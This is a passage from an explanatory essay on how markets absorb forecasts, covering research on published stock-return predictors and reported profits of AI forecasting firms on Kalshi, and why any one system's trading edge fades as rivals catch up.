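Reactions like these don't necessarily make prediction harder to improve, since the traffic app needed only one extra fact, how strongly drivers respond. But they do make old data less reliable. *As good as it gets?* (2024) cites the view that an outcome is predictable only if it has recurred consistently under a known range of conditions. A widely used forecast can create conditions that have never occurred.

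### How markets use up a forecast

Financial markets react to forecasts particularly fast, because people can make money from any prediction that the price doesn't yet include. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a bill passes and costs 50 cents. A trader whose reliable system estimates a 64% chance of passage expects to make 14 cents on each contract. Her buying raises the price, and she stops when it is so close to 64 cents that fees would take the remaining profit. The market's forecast has improved, and her system no longer has an advantage over it. Goel and colleagues describe this as the theoretical reason to expect that no poll or model will beat a market for long.

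The best-known measurement of this effect comes from the stock market. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), the economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 company characteristics that published studies had found to predict share returns. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the shares it predicted would do well and betting against those it predicted would do badly.

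| Period | Average return compared with the original study | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The years covered by the original study | | 10% |
| Later years, before publication | 26% lower | 7.4% |
| After publication | 58% lower | 4.2% |

Some of the original findings must have been flukes, because researchers try many characteristics and publish the ones that work. A fluke would disappear as soon as the study's data ended, whether or not anyone read the study. McLean and Pontiff therefore treated the 26% fall as an upper limit on the effect of flukes, and attributed the further fall of 32 points to investors who learned about the predictors from the studies and traded on them. Other changes over the same years, such as cheaper trading, may also have contributed.

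The returns did not vanish completely. They held up better among shares that are costly or risky to trade, as one would expect if trading caused the decline. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz had argued in 1980 that prices can never reflect all available information when information is costly, because if they did, nobody could earn back the cost of collecting it.

### Profits of AI traders

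By 2026 several companies were reporting profits from AI forecasts. According to the Hindustan Times, a developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. FutureSearch, a rival, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio. It also claims to be beating the stock market, and Alexander heard one founder say the margin was 25%.

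The largest profit is the weakest guide to what AI forecasters can usually do. It was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and people hear about such results because they are extreme. Turning $35 into $1.94 million takes about 16 doublings. If a million people each started with $35 and repeatedly bet everything on fair coin tosses, about 15 of them would win 16 times in a row. Skill is a much better explanation if the money came from hundreds of separate bets, as Alexander suggests in describing how such systems trade, but testing this properly would require the full list of bets and the results of everyone who tried something similar.

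FutureSearch's 6% is less striking and perhaps more typical, though it covers only about three months. These companies also sell forecasts, so they have a reason to publicise their successes, and companies that lost money have little reason to report their losses.

Even real profits wouldn't prove that AI forecasts are more accurate than those of the best human forecasters, because an AI that was only as good as a professional could make money on contracts that no professional had time to study. Alexander notes that a person may need hours to find a mispriced contract and decide how much to bet, whereas an AI system can cover hundreds of markets a week. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

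### Why an advantage doesn't last

Alexander asked the developer who had made nearly $2 million whether he could do it again. A second gain of the same percentage would have brought him more than $100 billion. He said no, because his system had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi, and others with similar systems were now competing for the rest.

Every dollar that one trader wins on a prediction market comes from another trader, and the exchange takes fees, so traders as a group lose money however skilled they are. A trader's profit depends on being more accurate than the price. Suppose ten rivals buy a system that also puts the bill's chance of passing at 64%. The price will be near 64 cents before the first trader can trade, and her forecast will earn her nothing, even though it is as accurate as before. If she improves it and correctly puts the chance at 70%, she can make up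 to 6 cents per contract on average until the others catch up.

They may catch up quickly, because many of these systems use the same few language models. Alexander had FutureSearch's and Preseen's systems forecast whether colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Their probabilities were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. This agreement suggests that the first system to trade on a question may leave little profit for the next, although, as in the Fragile Families contest, it doesn't show that the answer is right.

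Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds were usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts. He expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, leaving ordinary traders little chance of a profit. If he is right, falling profits will be a poor measure of how hard prediction is to improve, because accuracy could rise rapidly while each system's advantage over the others disappears.

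The effect on accuracy depends on what people are predicting. A bill's chance of passing doesn't usually depend on how good the traders are, so better systems can keep moving the market price closer to the best possible forecast. In the stock market, however, better forecasters remove more of the predictable part of future price changes by trading on their forecasts. If traders can tell today that a share will be worth $110 tomorrow, they will pay almost $110 for it today, and tomorrow's change will come mainly from news that none of them foresaw. As other forecasters improve, a trading system that stays the same will get worse at predicting price changes, and one that improves as fast as its rivals may do no better than before.
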